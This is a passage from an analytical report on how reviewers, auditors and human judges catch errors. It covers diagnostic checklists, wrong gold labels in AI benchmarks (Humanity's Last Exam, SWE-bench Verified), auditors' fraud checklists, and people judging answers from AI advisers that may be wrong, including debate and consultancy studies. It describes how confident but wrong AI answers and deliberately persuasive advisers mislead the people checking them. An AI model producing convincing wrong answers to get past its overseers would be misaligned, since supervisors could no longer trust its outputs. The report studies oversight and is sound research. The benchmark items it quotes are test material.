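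If the incomplete list did harm, it probably did so when students chose their final diagnosis. Students with that list wrote down the right diagnosis about as often as students with no list. But assuming all students picked their final answer from what they had written, those with the incomplete list chose the right diagnosis 65% of the time when they had written it down, compared with 77% for those with no list. The wrong diagnoses on the printed list may have seemed more credible because somebody had put them there.

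Students spent the most time on the cases where the checklist did not help, 81 seconds more than the control group. They ordered no more tests, and no more relevant ones, so the extra time went into considering the list instead of examining the patient. Effort would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the checklist worked.

At the accuracies in the table, even an incomplete checklist does better than no checklist if it contains the right diagnosis for more than about one patient in five. If the harm from an omission is as large as 15 points, the threshold rises to about two in five. A well-made list of common causes should meet either threshold. But the calculation gives no extra weight to rare diseases, which doctors are most likely to forget without a list and the list's writer is most likely to leave out. Auditors who use checklists against fraud have a harder problem,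 because the fraudster can choose a method that the list omits.

Reviews find no consistent benefit from checklists, perhaps partly because the lists differ in content. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), a systematic review, found only four studies of checklists. Two Canadian studies in cardiology reported better accuracy, and a study in emergency departments concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting additional diagnoses. The fourth found that a checklist of symptoms did no better than usual care. The trainees in *Diagnostic Errors* did not benefit significantly from checklists either. Kämmer and colleagues describe the evidence as scarce and contradictory. They say general checklists, which remind doctors to pause or consider alternatives, have not reduced errors substantially. Checklists for a particular symptom have done better, at least in difficult cases.

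The checklist made students more confident whether or not it helped them. Students given the incomplete list were on average 9 points more confident than the control group, but no more accurate. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague, so an incomplete checklist could also prevent later checks that might have caught the error.

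## Test questions for AI checked in minutes and rechecked at length

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with official answers, to measure what AI systems can do. If the official answer, called the gold label, is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point. Reviewers check the questions before a benchmark is released, sometimes spending only a few minutes on each. Later, more thorough rechecks of several benchmarks found many errors that the first reviewers missed. The rechecks also had different reviewers, tools and aims, so time is only one possible reason they found these errors.

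### Five minutes for an expert question

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 public questions, from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew, that nearly 1,000 experts wrote to be too hard for AI. Each author supplied an official answer and a written solution, called a rationale. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium first put each question to several leading AI models and sent only those the models failed to human reviewers, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded these and suggested improvements, and a second round of approval produced the final set.

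*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify the full rationale if that would take more than about five minutes. An expert can often tell in that time whether a question is clear and has a single answer, and the main purpose of the first round was to help question writers produce such questions. But reviewers were excused from checking the longest solutions, where a wrong step is hardest to find.

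Testing the questions on AI models first made the reviewers' job harder, because a question with a wrong official answer looks difficult when models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models were marked wrong on nearly all of these, such questions would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 submissions, or 27%. If reviewers then caught 70% of them and rejected no good questions, 10% of the remaining questions would still have wrong answers, twice the share among the original attempts.

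The question writers also had a reason to want approval. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The questions therefore count as outputs optimized to persuade, but only weakly, because the writers put their names to them and nobody selected them over many rounds for errors that reviewers overlook.

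### Four estimates for one benchmark

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, rechecked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues replied with an expert review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and audited samples of 300 questions from the whole benchmark.

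Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Alibaba, then rechecked all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, official answer and rationale. Several AI models attempted each question repeatedly, and Alibaba's experts weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, which led to 1,143 corrected versions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

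Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the rationale, so they can't all be counted as wrong answers. AI models' scores on the text-only questions give a better estimate. After the revision, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 38 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed, and 10 points higher on the text-only questions overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 10/38 of the total, or about 26%. The same calculation for the six other models gives 24% to 29%.

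| Who rechecked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% disputed |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | Wording or answer changed in about 26% |

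Much of the disagreement between FutureHouse and Phan and colleagues arises because they applied different standards. If a single dissent is enough to count a question as disputed, Phan and colleagues' estimate rises from 18% to 25%, which closes more than half the gap. An answer that conflicts with a published paper is also not always wrong, because question writers could draw on unpublished research. Zhai and colleagues' changes include repairs to notation, but when they found fault with an official answer, it was usually plainly incorrect (in about 70% of cases in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine).

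In one technique, an AI model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One of the corrected questions was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, because the difference comes from the hardware, not the method. A reviewer with five minutes could easily mistake the remark about chips for expert knowledge.

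The corrections could also be wrong. AI models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the changed questions, but this doesn't independently confirm the changes, because AI models had helped to identify faulty questions and suggest repairs. A long recheck can also end without a verdict, as it did for the 689 questions left uncertain. Some needed specialists or references that the team didn't have. Zhai and colleagues also set aside questions in subjects where answers are hard to verify, so the number doesn't measure what experts could settle with unlimited time.

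### Tests that reject correct programs

In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, an AI system tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and its fixes are then tested. The programmers who made the original fixes wrote the tests, which sometimes require details missing from the task description. These flaws are unintentional, since the programmers wrote the tests for their own projects and did not have to satisfy benchmark reviewers.

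OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task on a written scale from 0 to 3, judging whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, because it recognised that reviewers easily miss such problems. The screening excluded 68% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

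In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its engineers had found flaws that the screening missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In 26 others, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One set of tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

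OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. This selection raises the error rate in the sample, since a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher than this but well below the 59% found in the sample.

A model's success doesn't prove that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 later solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Some of the 362 tasks outside the audit may therefore have the same flaws.

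The original screening may still have caught most of the flawed tasks. Reviewers passed about 539 of the 1,699 tasks and excluded the other 1,160. If 16% of the tasks they passed were flawed, they missed about 88. They would then have caught 93% of the flawed tasks if every exclusion was justified, or 87% if only half were. Because so many tasks were flawed to begin with, even a miss rate of 7% to 13% left a noticeable share of errors in the benchmark. The miss rate would be higher if the 362 tasks also contain flaws, and lower if the engineers in 2026 objected to problems that reviewers in 2024 had noticed but rated as minor.

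### Missed errors in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The first raters included medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then went through its sections, eight on average, one by one. This second step, a form of structured deliberation, was meant to encourage a more careful review.

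Cecil and Freedman then had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators, who settle disputed labels. In nearly all of these, the first raters' labels had differed from each other or from GPT-5's. In 35 others, the researchers had worded the question to provoke an error, but neither the raters nor GPT-5 had reported one. Medical experts judged that 84% of the 834 sections contained an error, and fact-checkers, who had to find evidence in published sources, judged that 75% did.

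A first rater found only about 20% of the errors, whether the medical experts or the fact-checkers decided what counted as an error. GPT-5 found 71% by the medical experts' verdicts and 80% by the fact-checkers'. But the comparison favored GPT-5, because its objections had helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran it again without adjudicating the new objections, it did worse but still found far more errors than a single rater.

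Reading section by section revealed some errors that didn't show in the overall rating. Among answers with at least three sections, most that every first rater called fully accurate had an error in at least one section. But all the raters followed the same procedure, so the study can't show whether it improved their detection of errors.

The 20% figure could be too high or too low. Adjudicators counted some faults that the first raters had not been asked to look for, such as missing information and incorrect citations, which makes the raters look worse than they were. But most sections that nobody suspected never reached the adjudicators, so any errors in them count as correct text, which makes the raters look better.

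The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves. Two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the 114 sections that both had judged. They called 89% of these sections wrong, and two people who did so at random would agree 80% of the time. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, compared with 62% expected by chance.

Such results have two possible explanations. Nearly all the disputed sections may have contained errors, leaving few sound ones on which the experts could show that they agreed. Or the experts may have been ready to object to almost any section presented to them as doubtful. To find out which, researchers would need to mix in sections that nobody had questioned and see how often the experts objected to those.

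Cecil and Freedman also tried their method on MedExpert, a collection of labelled medical answers. Medical experts upheld 78% of GPT-5's objections to sections that the original labels treated as correct. Some of these errors could harm a patient, such as a false claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test. Others probably could not, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during the test. The original raters may have noticed some of the harmless errors and ignored them, because their task concerned potential harm.

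### What made the rechecks find more

A lack of expertise doesn't explain most of what the first reviewers missed. Experienced developers did both reviews of SWE-bench Verified, and the first reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in their fields. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals were among the first raters, and all three groups found few of the errors. Narrower specialists may have helped with Humanity's Last Exam, because a degree in biology doesn't qualify someone to judge every biology question.

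The number of reviewers could account for much of OpenAI's result, since adding reviewers helps when any one of them can raise an objection. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, three reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time. Six new reviewers will then find 88% of the remaining flaws, even if none reads for longer than the first three did.

Choosing suspect items for rechecking raises the share of flawed items in the rechecked set, which inflates the error rate without making reviewers any better at detecting errors. The reason for suspicion can also show reviewers where to look, which does improve detection. The first raters of the medical answers had about eight sections to review, while an adjudicator considered one section that had already been singled out. In the search model, this narrower search shortens τ.

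The adjudicators then read comments that explained the suspected error. Before seeing any comments, medical experts had reported a major error in 35% of their judgments, and in 12% they had said they needed to do more research. After reading the comments, some experts who had been unsure or had seen no error decided that there was one. Comments can help experts find real errors, but Cecil and Freedman warn about comments that are compelling but incorrect.

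Zhai and colleagues rechecked every question, so their result doesn't depend on selecting suspicious ones. But unlike the first reviewers, their experts could see where AI models repeatedly reached an answer different from the official one. This information can help an expert find a faulty answer within minutes, but it is less useful when the models make the same mistake as the question's author.

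The case for extra time is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, because the five-minute rule allowed reviewers to leave rationales unchecked. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept as they stood, 66% had a faulty rationale. Reviewers who worked through the whole solution could have noticed these faults, though some would have followed the same wrong reasoning.

All three benchmarks contained errors that people could find, so the first reviews could have been more accurate. But nobody varied the review time while keeping the reviewers, tools and instructions the same, so the results don't show how many more errors people find per extra minute. Researchers could estimate this by randomly assigning similar reviewers either five minutes or an hour per question, with the same reference material and no hint about which answers were in doubt.

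## Auditors using checklists against deliberate fraud

Independent auditors check a company's accounts for material misstatements, which are wrong figures large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Either error or fraud can cause these misstatements, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Assessing and responding to fraud risk* (2024) explains that auditors plan for both. A clerk who records a sale in the wrong year has made an honest mistake, but a manager who invents a sale to earn a bonus has designed the record to persuade the auditor, because the bonus depends on the auditor's approval.

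Checking more records works well against honest mistakes but can be useless against fraud. Suppose 2% of a company's invoices contain a mistake. An auditor who checks 50 invoices at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who checks 100 has an 87% chance. But if a manager has forged invoices to match invented sales, the forgeries agree with the accounts, and the auditor could compare every one of them without finding a discrepancy. Asking the supposed customers whether they bought anything would be a better test.

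Auditors spend the most effort on the figures that seem most likely to be wrong. The dissertation *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can exploit this by misstating figures that look safe.

### Red-flag questionnaires

Many audit firms give staff a list of red flags, or warning signs of fraud, such as heavy debt or a board that one family controls. In 1989 Karen Pincus tested whether a red-flag questionnaire helps senior auditors assess the risk of fraud. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference when the auditors assessed a company without fraud. When they assessed a company with fraud, those who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who didn't. The questionnaire therefore seems to have made the auditors worse at telling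 the two companies apart, although the result may depend on which red flags the fraud case contained.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found much the same in a study of 69 auditors, using a real fraud case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without one. Because the case was fraudulent, the lower ratings were less accurate. But the study had no honest company for comparison, so the checklist may have made auditors less suspicious of companies in general.

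Wood's own experiment gave a different result. In it, 140 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of 38 months' experience, read about a fictional textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats and managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. In the low-risk version, outsiders held six of the seven seats and managers received plain salaries. Some auditors had to complete a questionnaire with 19 red flags. Some also read six irrelevant facts, for example that the company had cancelled one of its 11 holidays. The table shows their average ratings of the likelihood of fraud, on a scale from 0 to 9.

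| | Low-risk company | High-risk company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only, no questionnaire | 5.61 | 6.07 | 0.46 |
| Relevant facts only, questionnaire | 5.58 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| Irrelevant facts added, no questionnaire | 5.37 | 6.60 | 1.23 |
| Irrelevant facts added, questionnaire | 4.82 | 6.50 | 1.68 |

Wood concluded that the questionnaire impaired judgment, because irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors who used it by an average of 0.63 points and hardly affected the other auditors' ratings. But the last column supports a more favorable view, because auditors who used the questionnaire distinguished more sharply between the two versions of the company, with or without irrelevant facts. They also rated the high-risk company no lower overall than the other auditors did, so the experiment does not reproduce Pincus's result.

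Neither interpretation is certain, because each group had only 15 to 20 auditors and Wood's main comparison was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). The case also had no correct answer, because the publisher was fictional and there was no fact about whether it had committed fraud. Auditors with the questionnaire took an average of 26 minutes on the task, only slightly longer than the 23 minutes for those without it.

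Questionnaires have done better at finding weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the routines that prevent errors and theft. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites a 2006 experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau in which auditors with a questionnaire identified more of these weaknesses than auditors without one. If one employee both approves and makes payments, for instance, usually nobody has tried to hide it, so an auditor who thinks to ask will find out.

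### Why a mostly clean list reassures

Pincus suggested that auditors without a questionnaire concentrate on whatever looks suspicious, while those with one spread their attention more evenly across good, neutral and bad signs. Most boxes on a long list will be clean even at a fraudulent company, and an auditor who forms an overall impression may let many clean boxes outweigh two or three serious warnings. Psychologists call a related error dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. Pincus also suspected that auditors with the questionnaire considered fewer of the relevant facts, which could happen if they gave less weight to unlisted signs. In that case, a list does the most harm when it omits the signs that matter, as with doctors' checklists that omit the right diagnosis.

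Van Rinsum and colleagues tested whether completing a checklist can reassure auditors about something it doesn't cover. They asked 55 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to judge accounting methods that flattered a company's results without breaking any explicit rule. Half of them first completed a checklist of the items the company had to disclose. The company had disclosed them all. This was no evidence that its methods were appropriate, but auditors who had completed the checklist judged the methods more acceptable. The effect was stronger when the company's managers had hired the auditor than when an independent committee had. Because the methods broke no rule, these auditors were more lenient but did not miss an error.

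In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen and colleagues (2017) found less dilution when auditors stated the risk of fraud as a frequency, such as the number of companies in a hundred, rather than as a probability.

Even an auditor who weighs every answer correctly can go wrong if the manager knows the list. Suppose that 10% of a group of companies commit fraud, and that each of ten red flags appears in 40% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the honest ones, independently of the others. If an auditor finds none of the ten, the probability of fraud falls from 10% to 0.6%. Now suppose that fraudulent managers hide each flag half the time. The flags then appear in 20% of both groups, and a clean list leaves the probability at 10%. An auditor who still relies on the old figures will underestimate the risk by a factor of 16. (The numbers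 are invented, and some flags, such as a family's control of the board, are hard to hide.)

### Better ratings and better plans

*Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, 1997) compared auditors who had a checklist, a statistical model, an expert system or no aid. The statistical model suggested a fraud-risk rating, and the expert system was a program designed to involve auditors more actively in reaching one. Auditors with the expert system distinguished best between levels of fraud risk, followed by those with the statistical model. Both groups did better than auditors with a checklist or no aid. A checklist leaves auditors to combine the answers themselves, and many reassuring answers can then outweigh a few serious warnings.

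Discussion can also raise suspicion where it is warranted. A US standard issued in 2002 requires audit teams to brainstorm about fraud on every audit. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) reports an experiment on such sessions. Teams produced fewer ideas in total than their members had produced alone, but more good ones, including some that were new. Teams also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had before the session, especially when fraud was present. The experiment compared the same auditors before and after the discussion, so part of the gain may have come from a second look at the case.

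Brainstorming may make a fraud checklist more useful. *The Impact Of Groups And Decision Aid Reliance On Fraud Risk Assessment* (2010) reports that groups who used a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, although they relied on the list less. A group can discuss how much each warning matters, which an auditor working alone with a checklist may never consider.

A higher risk rating helps detect fraud only if the auditor then plans a test that would expose it. In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective tests, though they were more eager to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who started from a standard audit plan designed less effective tests than those who started without one.

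Theodore Mock, Rajendra Srivastava and Arnold Wright found the same gap in 2017 with 76 experienced auditors. A formal model of fraud risk helped auditors rate low risks as low and high risks as high, while those using the traditional method rated both about the same. But the model did not lead to more effective tests. An earlier study by Steven Glover and colleagues (2003) suggests that auditors instead do more of the same testing, which fails against the forged invoices. After a new standard required auditors to assess fraud risk separately, they planned more testing when the risk was higher, but there was no evidence that they changed the kind of test.

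More information doesn't necessarily help either. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which auditors who had better access to material about a serious control weakness designed worse audit plans. Their proposed changes were inefficient and did little to detect the fraud.

Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, found that audit managers made more effective changes to a standard audit plan when they first had to reason strategically or when they brainstormed in groups. Reasoning strategically meant considering how the client might be concealing a fraud from the auditor. The researchers gave the managers a case with a high risk of fraud and compared their changes with those a panel of fraud experts recommended.

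*How Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Can Help Auditors Detect Fraud* (Hoffman and Zimbelman, 2012) reports that groups of audit managers who reasoned strategically together did not do significantly better than groups that only brainstormed, or than single audit managers who reasoned strategically. One audit manager reasoning strategically may therefore do about as well as a group, in far fewer hours of work. Strategic reasoning suits fraud detection because the way people hide fraud depends on the audit they expect. A company manager who expects the auditor to compare invoices with the accounts will forge invoices, and an auditor who foresees this will look for evidence that the company manager doesn't control.

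These gains are in how experts rated the quality of the plans. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they exposed the fraud. The case was also high-risk, so the experiment doesn't show how much unnecessary work the same question would create at honest companies.

### Recognising fraudulent companies

Experiments in which auditors give a verdict come closer to measuring detection. *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier studies in which fewer than half of audit partners detected fraud that researchers had planted in written cases. For their own experiment, Hobson and colleagues recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged four real companies from their financial statements and about seven minutes of a conference call in which the chief executive answered analysts'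 questions. The auditors knew that half the companies in the pool were fraudulent.

About half of the auditors also learned that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that signs of this discomfort can help reveal deception.

| | No mention of discomfort | Told about discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies accepted (false positive rate) | 57% | 30% |
| Honest companies suspected | 17% | 28% |

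Without the instruction, these very experienced auditors did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies, even with up to half an hour for each. A few sentences of guidance cut the false positive rate by 27 percentage points. They also raised the share of honest companies that auditors suspected by 11 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

If the increase is real, it would matter a great deal because most companies are honest. Among 1,000 companies of which 10 are fraudulent, the instruction would raise the number of frauds auditors recognise from about 4 to 7, and the number of honest companies they suspect from about 170 to 280. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes auditors to clear an honest company.

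The experiment probably overstates how much the instruction helps. Hobson and colleagues chose eight of the ten companies because voice analysis showed a wide difference in discomfort between fraudulent and honest executives, so the instruction directed auditors to a cue that the researchers knew was usually there. The fraud labels are also imperfect. A company counted as fraudulent if it had corrected its results and then faced a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit, either of which can follow an honest mistake.

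Experience also seems to matter. The Illinois News Bureau reports that audit students given the same guidance still did no better than chance. Hobson and colleagues think experienced auditors can recognise signs of fraud but have learned to explain them away. Investigating a suspicion takes time, strains relations with the client and usually brings the auditor little reward.

### Time budgets

Auditors work to budgets that set the hours for each task. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), a survey of practising auditors, found that dysfunctional behaviour rose sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. Under time pressure, auditors may, for example, sign off a test before finishing it or check only part of a sample (Pietsch and Messier, 2017). The sharp rise suggests that relaxing an unattainable budget would help more than adding hours to a comfortable one. But auditors who cut corners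 may also be more likely to call their budgets unrealistic.

Time pressure may be particularly harmful to fraud detection. *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects* (Braun, 2000) reports an experiment in which auditors under time pressure concentrated on documenting the number of misstatements and paid less attention to features that might indicate fraud. Suppose an auditor finds ten small errors, all of which increase profit. Each looks like an ordinary slip, and an auditor who only counts them will miss that they all favor higher profit. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower profit, the chance that all ten would raise it is about 1 in 1,000.

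Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, found that time pressure harmed performance at different rates in two audit tasks, and they warn planners against assuming a uniform effect. Pressure can even reduce some errors of judgment. Wood cites a 1997 experiment by Steven Glover in which it reduced dilution, the weakening of judgments by irrelevant facts, perhaps because hurried auditors ignored more of those facts. This evidence concerns auditors with too little time, so it doesn't show whether hours beyond an adequate budget would uncover more fraud.

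### From written cases to real audits

Written cases may underestimate what auditors can find, because a case contains a fixed set of facts, while a real auditor can demand documents, visit a warehouse or question staff. Kassem and Omoteso (2023), in *Effective methods for detecting fraudulent financial reporting*, interviewed 24 experienced auditors about frauds they had detected and counted 58 methods the auditors had used. The interviews can't show how often the same methods failed, since an auditor who misses a fraud may never learn of it.

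In other respects, real audits are harder than experiments. Real managers can respond to the auditor, unlike those in a written case, and their manner may be persuasive. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors’ eyes* describes an experiment with 67 senior auditors in which confident statements from the managers of a high-risk company influenced the depth and quality of the audit. Experiments also tend to use cases where fraud is present or likely, and their participants don't risk losing a client by reporting suspected fraud.

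Auditors also do not always carry out a procedure as well in practice as in an experiment. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, a survey about brainstorming sessions on 179 real audits, found that the sessions varied considerably in quality. It also found some evidence that auditors' risk ratings reflected the warning signs more closely after good sessions. Landis, Jerris and Braswell note that in 2007 the US audit regulator raised concerns about firms that fell short of the brainstorming requirements.

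*Real Examples of Why Financial Statement Audits Cannot Detect All Fraud* (2016), which draws on an expert witness's experience of major fraud cases, argues that certain factors can make a fraud nearly impossible for auditors to detect. Even asking the customers, which is the better test for invented sales, fails if a customer has agreed to lie.

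## Judges who consult an expert or an AI that may be wrong

A judge, here a person who asks an expert or an AI about an unfamiliar subject, often has only the answer and the adviser's reasons for it. An auditor who doubts a manager's figures, by contrast, can look for records that the manager doesn't control. With more time, the judge can consult other sources or question the adviser further. Experimenters have tried both, with advisers that made honest mistakes and advisers assigned to argue for a wrong answer.

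### Twenty minutes of research on an AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were mostly but not always correct, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and revised their estimates again.

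GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Its errors were close to honest mistakes, because nobody had asked it to defend a wrong answer. But OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, which can make a model's errors more convincing.

Half the participants also received guidelines, a form of structured deliberation. These were six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer. For one Lojban translation, the list began with the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options. The table shows how often participants ended up favouring the right option.

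| | Both waves | First wave (67 people) | Second wave (39 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and guidelines | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| No AI answer (10 other people) | 73% | – | – |

Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75% and saved 16 hours of research.

Participants who saw GPT-4's answers seem to have mostly adopted them. Their scores clustered around 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. Scores varied much more among the ten people who worked without an AI answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the true average for those working alone could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

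Overall accuracy can be 74% even when the false positive rate is very high. For example, if participants accepted 90% of GPT-4's right answers, they must have accepted 74% of its wrong ones.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. But between their first and last estimates, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so reading and research together gave them some ability to tell the two apart. Across all questions, the odds they gave the right option roughly doubled during the research. The evidence model produces this pattern when the evidence is misleading on a minority of items.

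Higher average confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove that more people accepted it. Some participants may have found the error while others became more confident in an answer they had already accepted.

### Why finding nothing wrong was reassuring

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes participants who became more confident in a wrong answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right.

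Finding nothing that contradicts an AI's answer is good evidence for the answer only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong one. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time and that a judge never finds a contradiction when the AI is right. If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing should raise the judge's confidence from 75% to 94%. If it would expose only 10% of them, confidence should rise only to 77%. A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes may be able to catch few wrong answers, but may become as confident as if they could catch most of them.

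A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. The bias persisted in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each right answer.

For the questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its guidelines likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that misinterprets a question may also fail to identify the fact that would reveal the mistake.

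In the first wave, participants with guidelines were about 2 percentage points less accurate than the others, or one question in 48 (p = 0.027). Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidelines divided people's attention and that some followed them mechanically. This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers had introduced the $15 bonus and told participants they could take longer than 20 minutes. These changes may have encouraged everyone to research more thoroughly, but few people took the extra time, and accuracy without guidelines stayed at 74%. The second wave was also smaller, and a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests the difference between the waves could be due to chance.

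### Questioning the AI

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an AI model, GPT-3.5, instead of searching online. Each person answered four questions on similar subjects and spent a median of about seven minutes on each. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but this was still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the answers GPT-3.5 had given in a test beforehand.

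Each of the 192 participants faced one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly in that test, and 72 chose the right option anyway. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what they had learned. Looking for contradictions works when a model's errors are inconsistent, but a judge would find none if the model repeated the same false account.

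In a study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants first read arguments by GPT-3.5 for both options. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a clear benefit. But they did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly.

Longer conversations with an AI do not necessarily lead to better answers. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with an AI about factual questions did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the AI's answer. Harder questions could explain both the longer conversations and the errors.

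### An expert who argues for the wrong answer

An adviser who wants to persuade can also choose which facts the judge sees. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using hard questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The judges could not see the story. In consultancy, they questioned one person who had read it and was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In debate, two people who had read it argued for opposite answers. Consultants and debaters, most of them members of a university debating team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

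After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who was immediately certain of the right answer would score almost 0, and one who immediately said 50% would score −1.

| | One consultant | Two debaters |
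|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of the story quoted | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Average score | −1.24 | −0.89 |

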